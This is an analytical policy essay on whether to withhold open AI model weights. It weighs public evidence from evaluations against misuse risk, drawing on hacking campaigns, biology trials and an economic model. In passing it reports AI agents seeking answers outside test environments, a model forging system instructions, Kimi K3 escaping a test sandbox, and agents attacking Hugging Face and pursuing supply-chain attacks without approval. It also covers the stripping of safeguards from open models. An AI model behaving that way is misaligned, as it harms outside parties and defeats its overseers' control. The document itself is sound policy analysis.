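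CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on servers it controlled, so it could use PortBench without showing the questions to DeepSeek. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set up the model correctly. When it tested GLM-5.2, it avoided Z.ai's API and noted that tests through an API might give different results.

The weights also let outsiders check CAISI's findings, which is useful because CAISI isn't a neutral party. When the agency published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, NIST, the standards institute that houses it, quoted the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". A skeptical researcher outside the US can download the same model and rerun the public benchmarks, though not the private ones.

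The testing of Kimi K3 suggests what evidence would remain if a Chinese developer sold access to a model but withheld the weights. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. Because of how the model was hosted, they could run only a selection of hacking tests, and they had to estimate its overall hacking ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks. This estimate was more uncertain than those for other models, which they had tested on a wider range of tasks.

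Evaluators still learned a lot. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious kind of attack. The best American models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on the simulated corporate network where GLM-5.2 had stalled at step 11, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts.

This was important news about the best open-weight developer's newest model, and the evaluators had it before the weights came out. If Moonshot had only sold access, the public would probably still have learned this, but it would have missed the later independent work, such as the security company Irregular's tests. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the company ran the model on its own servers and used three sets of tests, one of which involved looking for vulnerabilities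 in real targets.

Chinese developers also publish technical papers, some of them surprisingly candid. Colville found that Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek had described agents using network access to look for answers outside a test environment. DeepSeek reported that its model had also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. Foreign testers couldn't have learned about these incidents from the weights, because they happened on the company's own computers.

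The papers leave a lot out, though. Colville notes that many Chinese developers withhold details of their internal safety tests. MiniMax has written about some forms of cheating by its models but not about whether they tried to leave their test environments. Z.ai published no results on hacking, agent security or safeguards for GLM-5.2, so foreigners had to measure these themselves.

Some sources can also disappear. Z.ai used to keep a public list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, but the list is no longer on its website. The company now says it will publish future findings through state databases. It can't withdraw the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded.

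So the narrower claim is mostly right. Weights are the best evidence about Chinese models that foreigners can check, and they are nearly the only evidence for fine-tuning and internal study. API access can replace much of the rest, provided the developer keeps selling to foreigners and doesn't adjust the model for testers. If a developer withdrew both weights and API access, foreigners would rely mainly on its papers and leaks.

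Even when a developer publishes weights, foreigners can't tell whether it has a better unreleased model. This may be why tests do little to calm American fears about China. In June 2026, just after Z.ai published GLM-5.2, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* described China's progress toward the most advanced models as one of the biggest unknowns in AI security. According to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind, but many Americans still worry about a secret advantage. Withholding weights would probably make that worry harder to answer.

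### How quickly the evidence would age

Weights that developers have already published would remain available if new releases stopped. Researchers could keep testing, fine-tuning and studying them for years, with better tools than they have now. But the models would become less useful for understanding the newest systems.

Suppose the best open model is 4 months behind the best closed one, and then every leading developer stops publishing weights for a year. If closed models keep improving, the newest model that outsiders can inspect will be 16 months behind. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, and the best score on it has been rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate:

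gap in points = 14 × (initial lag + months without a release) ÷ 12

The gap starts at about 5 points and grows to about 19. Other estimates of the initial lag give similar results:

| Initial lag | Lag after a year | Initial gap | Gap after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 months | 3.5 points | 17.5 points |
| 4 months | 16 months | 4.7 points | 18.7 points |
| 6 months | 18 months | 7 points | 21 points |
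| 9 months | 21 months | 10.5 points | 24.5 points |

The nine-month case uses the upper projection that Tom's Hardware gave for Chinese models in November. A year without releases adds 14 points whatever the initial lag, so the result depends much more on the pace of progress than on the lag estimate.

The calculation assumes steady progress, which may be wrong for hacking. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and Kimi K3 a month later. If open releases had stopped between them, GLM-5.2 would have been the newest model open to inspection, even though Kimi K3 could sometimes finish AISI's simulated attack. One month can matter a lot when a capability is close to a legal threshold.

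It also assumes that everyone stops. If Chinese developers stopped but Amazon kept publishing models like Ergo, the newest open model might remain only about six months behind, which would preserve much of the evidence about open models in general. But an American model would provide little evidence about what Moonshot or Alibaba had built.

Some research would suffer less than these numbers suggest. Researchers developing a method for detecting hidden abilities can probably use a model that is 16 months old, but checking whether a new model violates a capability ban requires that model.

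### What governments would still know

Governments can know things about AI that the public doesn't. AISI measured the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models through most of 2025, but it didn't publish an analysis until July 2026. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report, with a classified annex, on Chinese AI models. The public part warns that ordinary tests may miss some of the ways these models behave differently.

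If American developers withheld more weights, the US and British governments might lose little, as long as the companies kept giving them access. University researchers and other governments without that access would lose more. They could read what AISI chose to publish, but they couldn't check it or investigate questions that AISI hadn't asked.

If Chinese developers withheld their weights, both the public and Western governments would lose evidence. CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 both relied on published weights. Intelligence agencies might make up part of the loss, but stolen documents and informants are poor substitutes for a model that evaluators can test thousands of times.

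The Chinese government would lose much less. Its rules already require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but impose no equivalent duty to tell the public. It can also order a domestic developer to cooperate with a test.

This imbalance would matter if an international capability ban depended on governments accusing one another of violations. If a Chinese developer had published its model's weights, Britain could test the model, accuse the developer of a violation, and invite any other country to repeat the test. If the evidence came from an informant, Britain might be unable to show it to anyone without exposing the source.

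## How much risk does withholding hazardous weights remove?

Withholding weights deprives the public of evidence, but it may also keep a dangerous model away from people who would misuse it. How much protection it gives depends on who those people are and what they could use instead.

### Why developers can't undo a release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor the model's use, cut off users or withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards. In August 2025, AISI called open models the lifeblood of open AI research but warned that they let harmful abilities spread quickly and irreversibly. In a July 2026 post on hacking, it applied this warning to highly cyber-capable models in particular.

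When the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A developer can't switch off a model for everyone once its weights have been published.

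The other event involved ARTEX, a free program that connects AI models to hacking tools. Its developer withdrew the code in October because people were misusing it, but copies kept circulating, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. In November, Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers were using ARTEX, as TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* reports. A leading model's weights are a much larger file, which may slow copying but won't prevent it.

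### What attackers have done with open models

The best-documented case so far is a campaign by Vapor Panda, a hacking group that the security company CrowdStrike links to China. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) summarizes CrowdStrike's findings. Over 11 days in October 2026, the group used ARTEX, which ran mostly on a DeepSeek model, to attack more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries and American defense companies. A human operator gave instructions at key decision points, and AI agents planned the steps and chose the commands.

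CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had operated inside the networks of nine organizations. It also told the news site CyberScoop that they had compromised about 140, including cases in which it had only moderate confidence, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, said a person hacking by hand typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

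The agents mostly made familiar attacks faster. In an attack on a Greek government body, for example, the operator gave the agent a 2022 file of login keys that the organization had probably never changed. Meyers told Korean reporters that organizations with good monitoring could still detect such attacks, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*.

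Withholding DeepSeek's weights might not have prevented the campaign. Vapor Panda may have run the model on its own machines, but nobody has established this publicly, and the group could instead have bought access from DeepSeek. If it did, DeepSeek could have closed its account whether or not the weights were public. The group also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify, and ARTEX's documentation suggests it also works with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The security company Deepwatch describes another campaign in which suspected Chinese state hackers paired DeepSeek V4-Pro with Anthropic's Claude Code.

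Price probably matters as much as openness. AISI estimated what it costs to process 100 million tokens in its simulated network attacks, and one of Vapor Panda's intrusions used about 1.4 billion input tokens. Scaling up AISI's estimates gives a rough comparison:

| Model | 100 million tokens | 1.4 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | $1.19 | $17 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | $46 | $644 |
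| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | $85 | $1,190 |

The actual costs would depend on the ratio of input to output and on discounts for repeated text. Even so, an attacker with hundreds of targets has an obvious reason to choose DeepSeek.

In August, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 also said Chinese hackers preferred DeepSeek for its low cost and weak safeguards, according to The Business Times' *Deepseek ‘AI of choice’ for hackers, who use it to boost attacks*. TeamT5 hadn't recorded any incident involving the more powerful Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run. Kimi K3's weights had been public for only a few weeks at most, so the lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence. But if attackers generally prefer cheap models, much of today's AI-assisted hacking would continue under a rule that kept only the most capable weights private.

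Incident counts can't show how much open models add to the danger. According to RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from a British defense and security institute, most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models. That may be partly because misuse of closed models is easier to detect. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. The company could report this because it runs Claude on its own systems, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

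### Can AI help novices in a biology laboratory?

A single successful biological attack could do enormous harm, so even a small increase in the number of people who could carry one out matters. The best experimental evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks to work through tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence.

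The trial randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use the internet but no language models, and 77 to a group that could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which can block dangerous requests, were off, so the second group's access is a reasonable stand-in for access to an open model of similar ability whose user has removed its safeguards.

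Only four people in the language-model group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

With so few successes, however, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The results are compatible with the models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. A trial would need roughly 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, using a one-sided test at the usual 5% level.

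Other results from the same trial suggest that the models helped somewhat. People with access to them got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that model access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

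The trial is also weak evidence about later models. Its participants struggled with molecular cloning partly because the models often gave them incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Newer models may make fewer of these errors. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that leading models consistently matched or outperformed biologists with PhDs on well-documented technical procedures, with more mixed results on tasks that required creativity. But these were tests of AI agents, so they don't show that a novice could finish the physical work.

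AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, was already more worrying than the trial. It found that access to AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. It also reported that novices had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Writing a workable plan is easier than carrying it out, which may explain much of the difference from Hong and colleagues' results. No randomized laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have been published yet.

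The trial suggests that publishing models as capable as those of mid-2025 would have added little risk from complete beginners working alone for a couple of months. It provides almost no evidence about trained biologists, who already have the hands-on skills that the participants lacked.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss, and what came next

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach the danger threshold that OpenAI's safety framework calls "High" capability, either in biology and chemistry or in hacking. It also covers whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

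*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss on biology tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking challenges. The modified versions scored lower than OpenAI's o3, which was itself below the High threshold. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little danger and went ahead.

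OpenAI's second question, about substitutes, is sensible because withholding a model doesn't protect anyone from a similar model that is already public. But each release raises the baseline against which the next one is judged. Ten developers could each truthfully say that their model had added little risk, even though together they had made open models much more dangerous.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticize the test for relying on a target that keeps changing and on OpenAI's internal standards, without outside oversight. They note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. Other people also published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed, roughly as OpenAI had assumed.

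Open models have improved a great deal since then, but public worst-case testing hasn't kept up, since neither AISI nor CAISI fine-tuned GLM-5.2.

Researchers have made more progress in testing whether developers can remove an ability before release. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (October 2026) examined this for models that work with proteins. Filtering the training data weakened the targeted ability and left others largely intact, but the protection didn't necessarily survive fine-tuning. A developer that filters its data and then publishes the weights may therefore remove less risk than its own tests suggest.

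### How long does withholding delay misuse?

If a rival soon publishes a comparable model, withholding a model's weights delays misuse only until the rival's release. For example, UK AISI and CAISI judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, the month after Kimi K3 came out. If GLM-5.3 was about as good at hacking, withholding Kimi K3's weights would have delayed misuse by a month or so.

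Attackers who rely on open weights currently get hacking abilities about half a year after closed developers first release them. The delay would be longer if all the leading open developers withheld hazardous weights. This is one advantage of a binding ban over voluntary restraint, since a cautious company can't achieve much alone.

AISI describes this gap as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. It also cautions that the past gap doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

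Delaying a model's release by a few months helps more against some threats than others. A company can often fix a software flaw within days of learning about it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worries that a capable model could help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. If he is right, a half-year delay in publishing a model with dangerous biological capabilities would postpone the danger but leave people almost as vulnerable when it arrived.

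Theft could cut short the delay that withholding weights creates. CrowdStrike (2026) attributes more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies to groups linked to China. That figure covers all technology companies, so it doesn't show that anyone has stolen a leading model's weights. A government that did steal them would probably keep them to itself, so the theft would end the delay for that government but not for ordinary criminals.

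When developers sell access to a model, others can also copy some of its abilities by training their own models on its outputs, known as distillation, even if the original weights stay secure. In an April memo, the White House accused groups based mainly in China of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models' capabilities, according to CoinGeek's *Chinese hackers top threat to AI, IP tech firms*. The Chinese embassy rejected American accusations of state-led corporate espionage. If one of these groups published the weights of a model trained this way, people with no access to the original could get some of its abilities.

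Withholding may give even less protection for specialized biology models, which are often much smaller than general ones. Someone who can rebuild a model from its published description doesn't need the weights, and Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AI coding agents could help people build or modify harmful versions.

### Who depends on public release?

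Withholding weights works best against people who have neither the skill to get around a closed model's safeguards nor the money to train or steal a model. The developer of a closed model can refuse their requests and ban them if they persist. Some may still do serious damage with what is already public. CrowdStrike thinks a single person in China was probably behind ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions, which suggests that the right tools can make one attacker much more effective.

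Organized criminals have more options, such as opening accounts under false names or paying someone who knows how to get around the safeguards. TeamT5 says Chinese hackers want Western models but find their safeguards much harder to bypass than DeepSeek's. Withholding weights would therefore raise these groups' costs and slow them down, but it wouldn't stop all of them. The Business Times reports that a small Chinese company selling hacking tools used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank.

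Withholding weights affects states the least, because a government with capable AI developers at home can order them to hand over an unpublished model. Smaller states might depend more on open weights, though some could buy access or steal what they need.

The value of withholding therefore depends on which of these groups poses the greatest danger. For espionage, that is probably states, and withholding does little to reduce the risk from them. For a biological attack intended to kill as many people as possible, lone attackers and small groups may be the greater danger, since most governments would fear retaliation or an outbreak among their own people. Withholding could remove a large share of this risk if future models give real help to untrained people.

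### What harm can closed models still do?

The AI agents known to have attacked outside organizations without authorization in mid-2026 ran on closed models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. During a routine cyber test at AISI, agents took sustained, unapproved action against real people and organizations. In October, AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its targets through software or suppliers they trust) in that incident. AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra pursued such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

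Open models have misbehaved too, as Kimi K3 did when it broke out of AISI's test environment. Closed models caused the most serious known incidents, which isn't surprising because the most capable models are closed. Keeping their weights private didn't prevent the attacks, but publishing them might have made similar incidents more common by letting more people run the models with weaker controls.

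Openness helped with the response in one case. According to CBS News, Hugging Face used open models to investigate the break-in because the safeguards on Anthropic's closed models misclassified its analysis as an attack and blocked it. Closed developers could prevent this problem by giving defenders less restricted versions, but defenders would have to arrange access before an attack.

A rule about publication would not cover a model that a state keeps secret. Amodei argued in July 2026 that the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to China's military and security services. His company sells closed models and competes with Chinese developers, so he has an interest in drawing attention to this danger. But the basic point holds for any government, because a military can use a model against other countries without releasing its weights.

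### Not publishing compared with not building

A developer that withholds a dangerous model removes one way for it to cause harm. A developer that never builds the dangerous ability removes several more:

| How harm could happen | If the developer withholds the weights | If the developer never builds the ability |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger downloads the model | Prevented | Prevented |
| A customer misuses it | Still possible, but the developer can intervene | Prevented |
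| Someone steals the weights | Still possible | The stolen model lacks the ability |
| The model's agents attack outsiders | Still possible | Less likely |
| The developer's government uses it | Still possible | Prevented |
| Another developer builds the same ability | Still possible | Still possible |

The table applies only if the ability is actually missing. If Moonshot filters hacking material out of its training data and someone restores the skill by fine-tuning, the result is closer to publishing the unfiltered model, though the attacker has to do extra work. Never building an ability also deprives defenders of it, which is a serious loss in hacking because the same skills help companies find their own weaknesses.

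A ban on possession is meant to produce the outcome in the right-hand column. If developers respond only by no longer publishing weights, the outcome is the one in the middle column, and paying customers, thieves and the developer's own government can still get access to the model. If a developer instead hides the model and stops selling access, customers can't misuse it, but outsiders lose the chance to learn what it can do before someone uses it against them.

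## When is the lost evidence worth more than the risk removed?

Withholding a model's weights deprives the public of some evidence and spares it some risk, but nobody has measured both in the same units. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) comes closest, with an economic model that adds up the benefits and harms of different ways of releasing a dangerous AI model. Its inputs are invented, so a government can't use the results to decide what to do about a particular AI model, but they help identify what the answer depends on.

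### Who would get the capability anyway?

Commey imagines a developer that has already built a model useful for both attack and defense. If the developer withholds it, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, train their own model on its outputs, or wait for a foreign developer to publish something similar. Opportunistic adversaries have little money or skill and mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders, the many organizations and volunteers that maintain and protect software, can also look for a substitute but have fewer ways to get one.

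Under withholding, sophisticated adversaries and defenders in Commey's model each find an adequate substitute at a random time. Each group has a constant yearly rate of finding one, *λ*, so its average wait is 1/*λ* years. The baseline rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months.

The next step is to count how long each group has the capability, giving less weight to later years. With a discount rate *ρ*, a group that finds a substitute at time *T* gets e^(−*ρT*)/*ρ* discounted years of use from then on. Averaging over all possible values of *T* gives:

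discounted years of access = *λ* ÷ [*ρ* × (*λ* + *ρ*)]

This total rises with *λ*, so withholding gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get about 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders about 1.90. Immediate release would give both groups 2.86.

Withholding a capability may still be the better choice even if defenders wait longer for it than the adversaries do. It delays the adversaries by about a year, which may prevent serious attacks. Release would also help opportunistic adversaries, who would otherwise have little chance of getting the capability. And an attacker may do more damage with a capability than a defender can prevent with it.

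Commey also calculates how much release would add by a given date. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−*λt*), where *λ* is the rate at which it finds one. If the capability is equally useful to adversaries and defenders, that chance is also the amount release adds to each group's expected capability. Suppose adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 per year and defenders at 1.5. After one year, release has added e^(−0.2) = 0.819 for adversaries and e^(−1.5) = 0.223 for defenders. Adversaries gain 3.7 times as much because most defenders would have found a substitute within the year anyway.

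At the baseline rates, the same formula gives 0.387 for adversaries and 0.497 for defenders, so release helps defenders slightly more. But in another of Commey's examples, adversaries gain more from release, by 0.677 to 0.607, because the capability is five times as useful to them, even though they find substitutes four times as fast as defenders.

Nobody has measured these rates for real groups. AISI's four-to-seven-month figure for hacking covers only the time until a comparable open model appears, and a criminal group or a hospital can take much longer to get one working. For example, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialized chips to run Kimi K3, which rules out most small defenders and most amateur attackers. Casper and colleagues also consider it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

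### How four release policies compare

Commey scores each policy by adding up its yearly benefits, then subtracting its yearly harms and a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. Open release incurs this penalty because copies of the weights can't be recalled. All the baseline scores are negative, so only the differences between them matter.

| Policy | What the developer does | Baseline score | Share of 2,048 settings won |
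|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | Gives selected defenders early access, then publishes the weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes at once, with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | Keeps the weights and decides who may use the model | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Publishes at once, with few safeguards | −1.955 | 6.8% |

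The last column comes from varying thirteen of the inputs together. It depends on the ranges Commey chose and doesn't measure how likely each policy is to be best in reality. With narrower ranges, controlled access was best in only 7.7% of the settings. With wider ranges, it was best in 32.3%, almost as many as safeguarded open weights.

A defender-first window gives defenders a head start only if they finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. If defenders deploy at rate *μ* and the window lasts *τ* years, the chance of this is:

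[*μ* ÷ (*μ* + *λ*)] × [1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)]

Here *λ* is the adversaries' rate. Suppose defenders need two years on average (*μ* = 0.5) and adversaries need three months (*λ* = 4). A one-year window succeeds with a probability of 0.110, and even an endless window would not raise that above one in nine. At baseline, defenders need about five months on average, and the best window lasts 1.72 years and has a 72% chance of success. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, since it is close to the paper's two-year maximum.

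*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about hacking by a different method, a game between an attacker and a defender. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker only needs a working exploit. Giving both sides the same model therefore leaves the attacker with fewer steps to complete, while giving it to the defender first creates a temporary lead. The paper mentions that Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release. But the researchers estimated the two sides' abilities by polling language models instead of human experts, so the Mozilla example is probably better evidence than the game's numbers.

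I doubt that safeguarded open weights deserve second place in Commey's baseline ranking. Commey assumes that default safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse because casual users won't bother to remove them. But Tse and colleagues point out that casual users don't have to, because a skilled team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result for anyone to download. People published hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss. With Commey's other inputs unchanged, controlled access would rank above safeguarded release if the safeguards deterred less than about 42% of opportunistic misuse. Commey doesn't report this threshold, but it follows from the paper's numbers.

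### How much would public evidence have to be worth?

Commey's model includes public evidence in a general yearly benefit that also covers privacy, competition, local control and several other advantages. At baseline, this benefit is 0.34 for safeguarded open weights and 0.08 for controlled access. Commey doesn't say how much of the 0.26 difference comes from evidence.

Commey doesn't calculate how much the evidence would have to be worth to change the ranking, but the inputs make it possible. Safeguarded release beats controlled access by 0.347. A permanent loss of *x* a year lowers the score by *x* ÷ 0.35, so the order reverses when *x* exceeds about 0.12. Safeguarded release would therefore still win if outsiders learned nothing from it, unless evidence makes up more than about 0.12 of the 0.26.

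The choice between immediate release and a defender-first window depends on much smaller amounts. The window leads by only 0.045, and outsiders can't study the weights until it ends. If Commey has undervalued public evidence by about 0.035 a year, immediate release would do as well as the 1.72-year window, though a shorter window might then beat both. So even a government that thinks defenders should go first has a good reason to keep the window short.

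Evidence also loses value over time, but Commey's approach treats benefits as continuing at the same rate forever. If the value of the evidence halved every year, it would have to start at about 0.36 a year to be worth as much as a constant 0.12. Commey's approach therefore probably overvalues evidence about one particular model.

### Evidence that improves later decisions

Commey leaves out an opposing consideration, that evidence from one release can improve decisions about the next. A regulator that learns how easily people restored a filtered skill in one open model will make better decisions about similar models. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) examines a related problem for companies adopting AI. A company can pay for a limited pilot, learn whether the technology suits it, and still choose whether to commit. A company that waits also keeps that choice but learns less about its own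 needs.

To see how much such learning could be worth, suppose a regulator must allow or block the next model, which has a 20% chance of being dangerous. In this example, with invented numbers, allowing a safe model gains 2, allowing a dangerous one loses 10, and blocking either yields 0. Without evidence, allowing the model yields 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4 on average, so the regulator blocks it.

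Now suppose earlier open releases have taught researchers to build a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Allowing only the models that pass yields 0.8 × 0.9 × 2 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 = 1.24. The evidence from those releases is then worth 1.24 per decision.

But some of that evidence may be available without public weights. If selected testers with private access could build a test that catches 80% of dangerous models, with the same false-alarm rate, the regulator would already get 1.04, and public release would add only 0.20. Evidence is also worth nothing to the regulator if it would make the same decision without that evidence. So public evidence is most valuable when the danger is uncertain and outsiders have no other good way to investigate it.

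The other major omissions from Commey's model are the ban itself and secret programs. The developer already has the dangerous AI model, no law punishes the developer for having it, and none of the four policies involves hiding it. The scores therefore help compare outcomes once a developer has decided to withhold its weights, but they don't predict how many developers a ban would cause to do so. They also don't apply to a hidden model. Controlled access scores as well as it does partly because customers can use the model and the developer can monitor them, and a hidden model has no outside customers.

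### Who should have to prove that a model is safe or dangerous?

The three best-known positions in the debate differ more over who should have to produce evidence than over whether it matters. Dario Amodei set out Anthropic's position in July 2026, after reports that American officials were considering a ban on US companies' use of Chinese open models. He was responding partly to an industry letter that Microsoft published that month and that OpenAI, Google and Nvidia also signed. Writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, Özcan and colleagues had proposed tiered release a year earlier.

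| Position | What it asks for | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and no blanket ban on open weights | Open weights may be more dangerous because nobody can monitor or withdraw them, but tests should settle this for each model |
| Industry letter | No prohibition on open weights, and protections that respond to demonstrated harms | Defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use, and outsiders can find problems in open models |
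| Centre for Future Generations | More openness for models with stronger evidence of safety, and no release if a developer can't make it safe | Release is irreversible, and current safeguards for open models are unreliable |

Amodei and the letter's signatories agree on some points. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and the signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. The two sides disagree mainly about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology, and wants to use tests to answer the question.

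Tests before release would answer only part of the question, because a fixed group of testers working for a few weeks can't show what millions of users will do with a model over the next two years. Amodei also says mandatory testing would have to be global and include China to work.

Özcan and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer that wants to publish. They suggest that vetted researchers could download riskier models under conditions like those for sensitive medical data, such as the UK Biobank's, or study them in a controlled environment without getting the weights. Either arrangement would preserve much of the evidence. They accept that capability gains may eventually make some models too dangerous for any tier of access, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

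AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should allow open models by default and restrict them only when they have confident evidence of unacceptable harm. But it allows for a requirement that models be evaluated by outsiders before release, so its position is closer to Amodei's than the title suggests.

Scarce evidence is a problem whichever side bears the burden of proof. If regulators need confident evidence before restricting a model, they may get it only after people have misused a model that nobody can recall. Developers who need strong evidence before publishing may lack it because too few outsiders have studied comparable open models. Giving a limited number of independent testers access before open release eases both problems, and I think it is the strongest part of the tiered proposal.

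Supporters of openness sometimes rely too heavily on the comparison with open-source software. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems can be the basis for more secure ones because anyone can examine them. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that when an Anthropic executive said open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Agentic AI Foundation, replied that people can fix the flaws they can see. Gilbert is right about a company that wants to secure its own system, but attackers can keep using the original copies of a dangerous open model after a corrected version is released.

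Defenders' need for access is a better argument, and Hugging Face's use of an open model to investigate the July 2026 attack gives it some support. Commey notes, however, that defenders could keep a private, vetted model for such emergencies without anyone publishing the weights. That would help large organizations that plan ahead, but probably not small ones that had never applied for access.

Commercial interests affect both sides of the debate. Commey points out that a developer who earns money from controlled access may favor more restriction than is good for society. A developer trying to win users or undercut a rival may publish too readily, since the harm from misuse falls on other people. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Tom's Hardware, in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that many safety concerns are genuine but that commercial considerations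 play a large part. OpenAI and Google have interests on both sides, since they signed the letter but keep their flagship models closed.

### A mildly hazardous model with many substitutes

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that could help attackers a little, and several similar open models are already available. If an adversary finds a substitute in three months on average, release adds only e^(−4), or about 0.02, to its expected capability after a year. Release may add just as little for opportunistic adversaries, provided the substitutes are open and easy to run. If all the substitutes are closed, safeguards and account checks may still stop them, so release could add much more.

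OpenAI's gpt-oss is a reasonable example, because withholding it would have kept little practical biology knowledge from anyone who could run DeepSeek R1-0528 or Kimi K2, which are also open. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger version of gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of this knowledge, and that the other two open models performed comparably. The best models were within five points of estimated human expert performance, so the knowledge wasn't trivial.

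Substitutes also reduce what outsiders would lose if the developer withheld the weights. A researcher who wants to study fine-tuning or a model's internal workings could use DeepSeek R1 instead. But outsiders would still lose the chance to check OpenAI's claims about gpt-oss, along with evidence specific to the model that matters to companies considering using it. Because publishing adds so little risk, avoiding those losses is probably enough to justify it, even without the other benefits.

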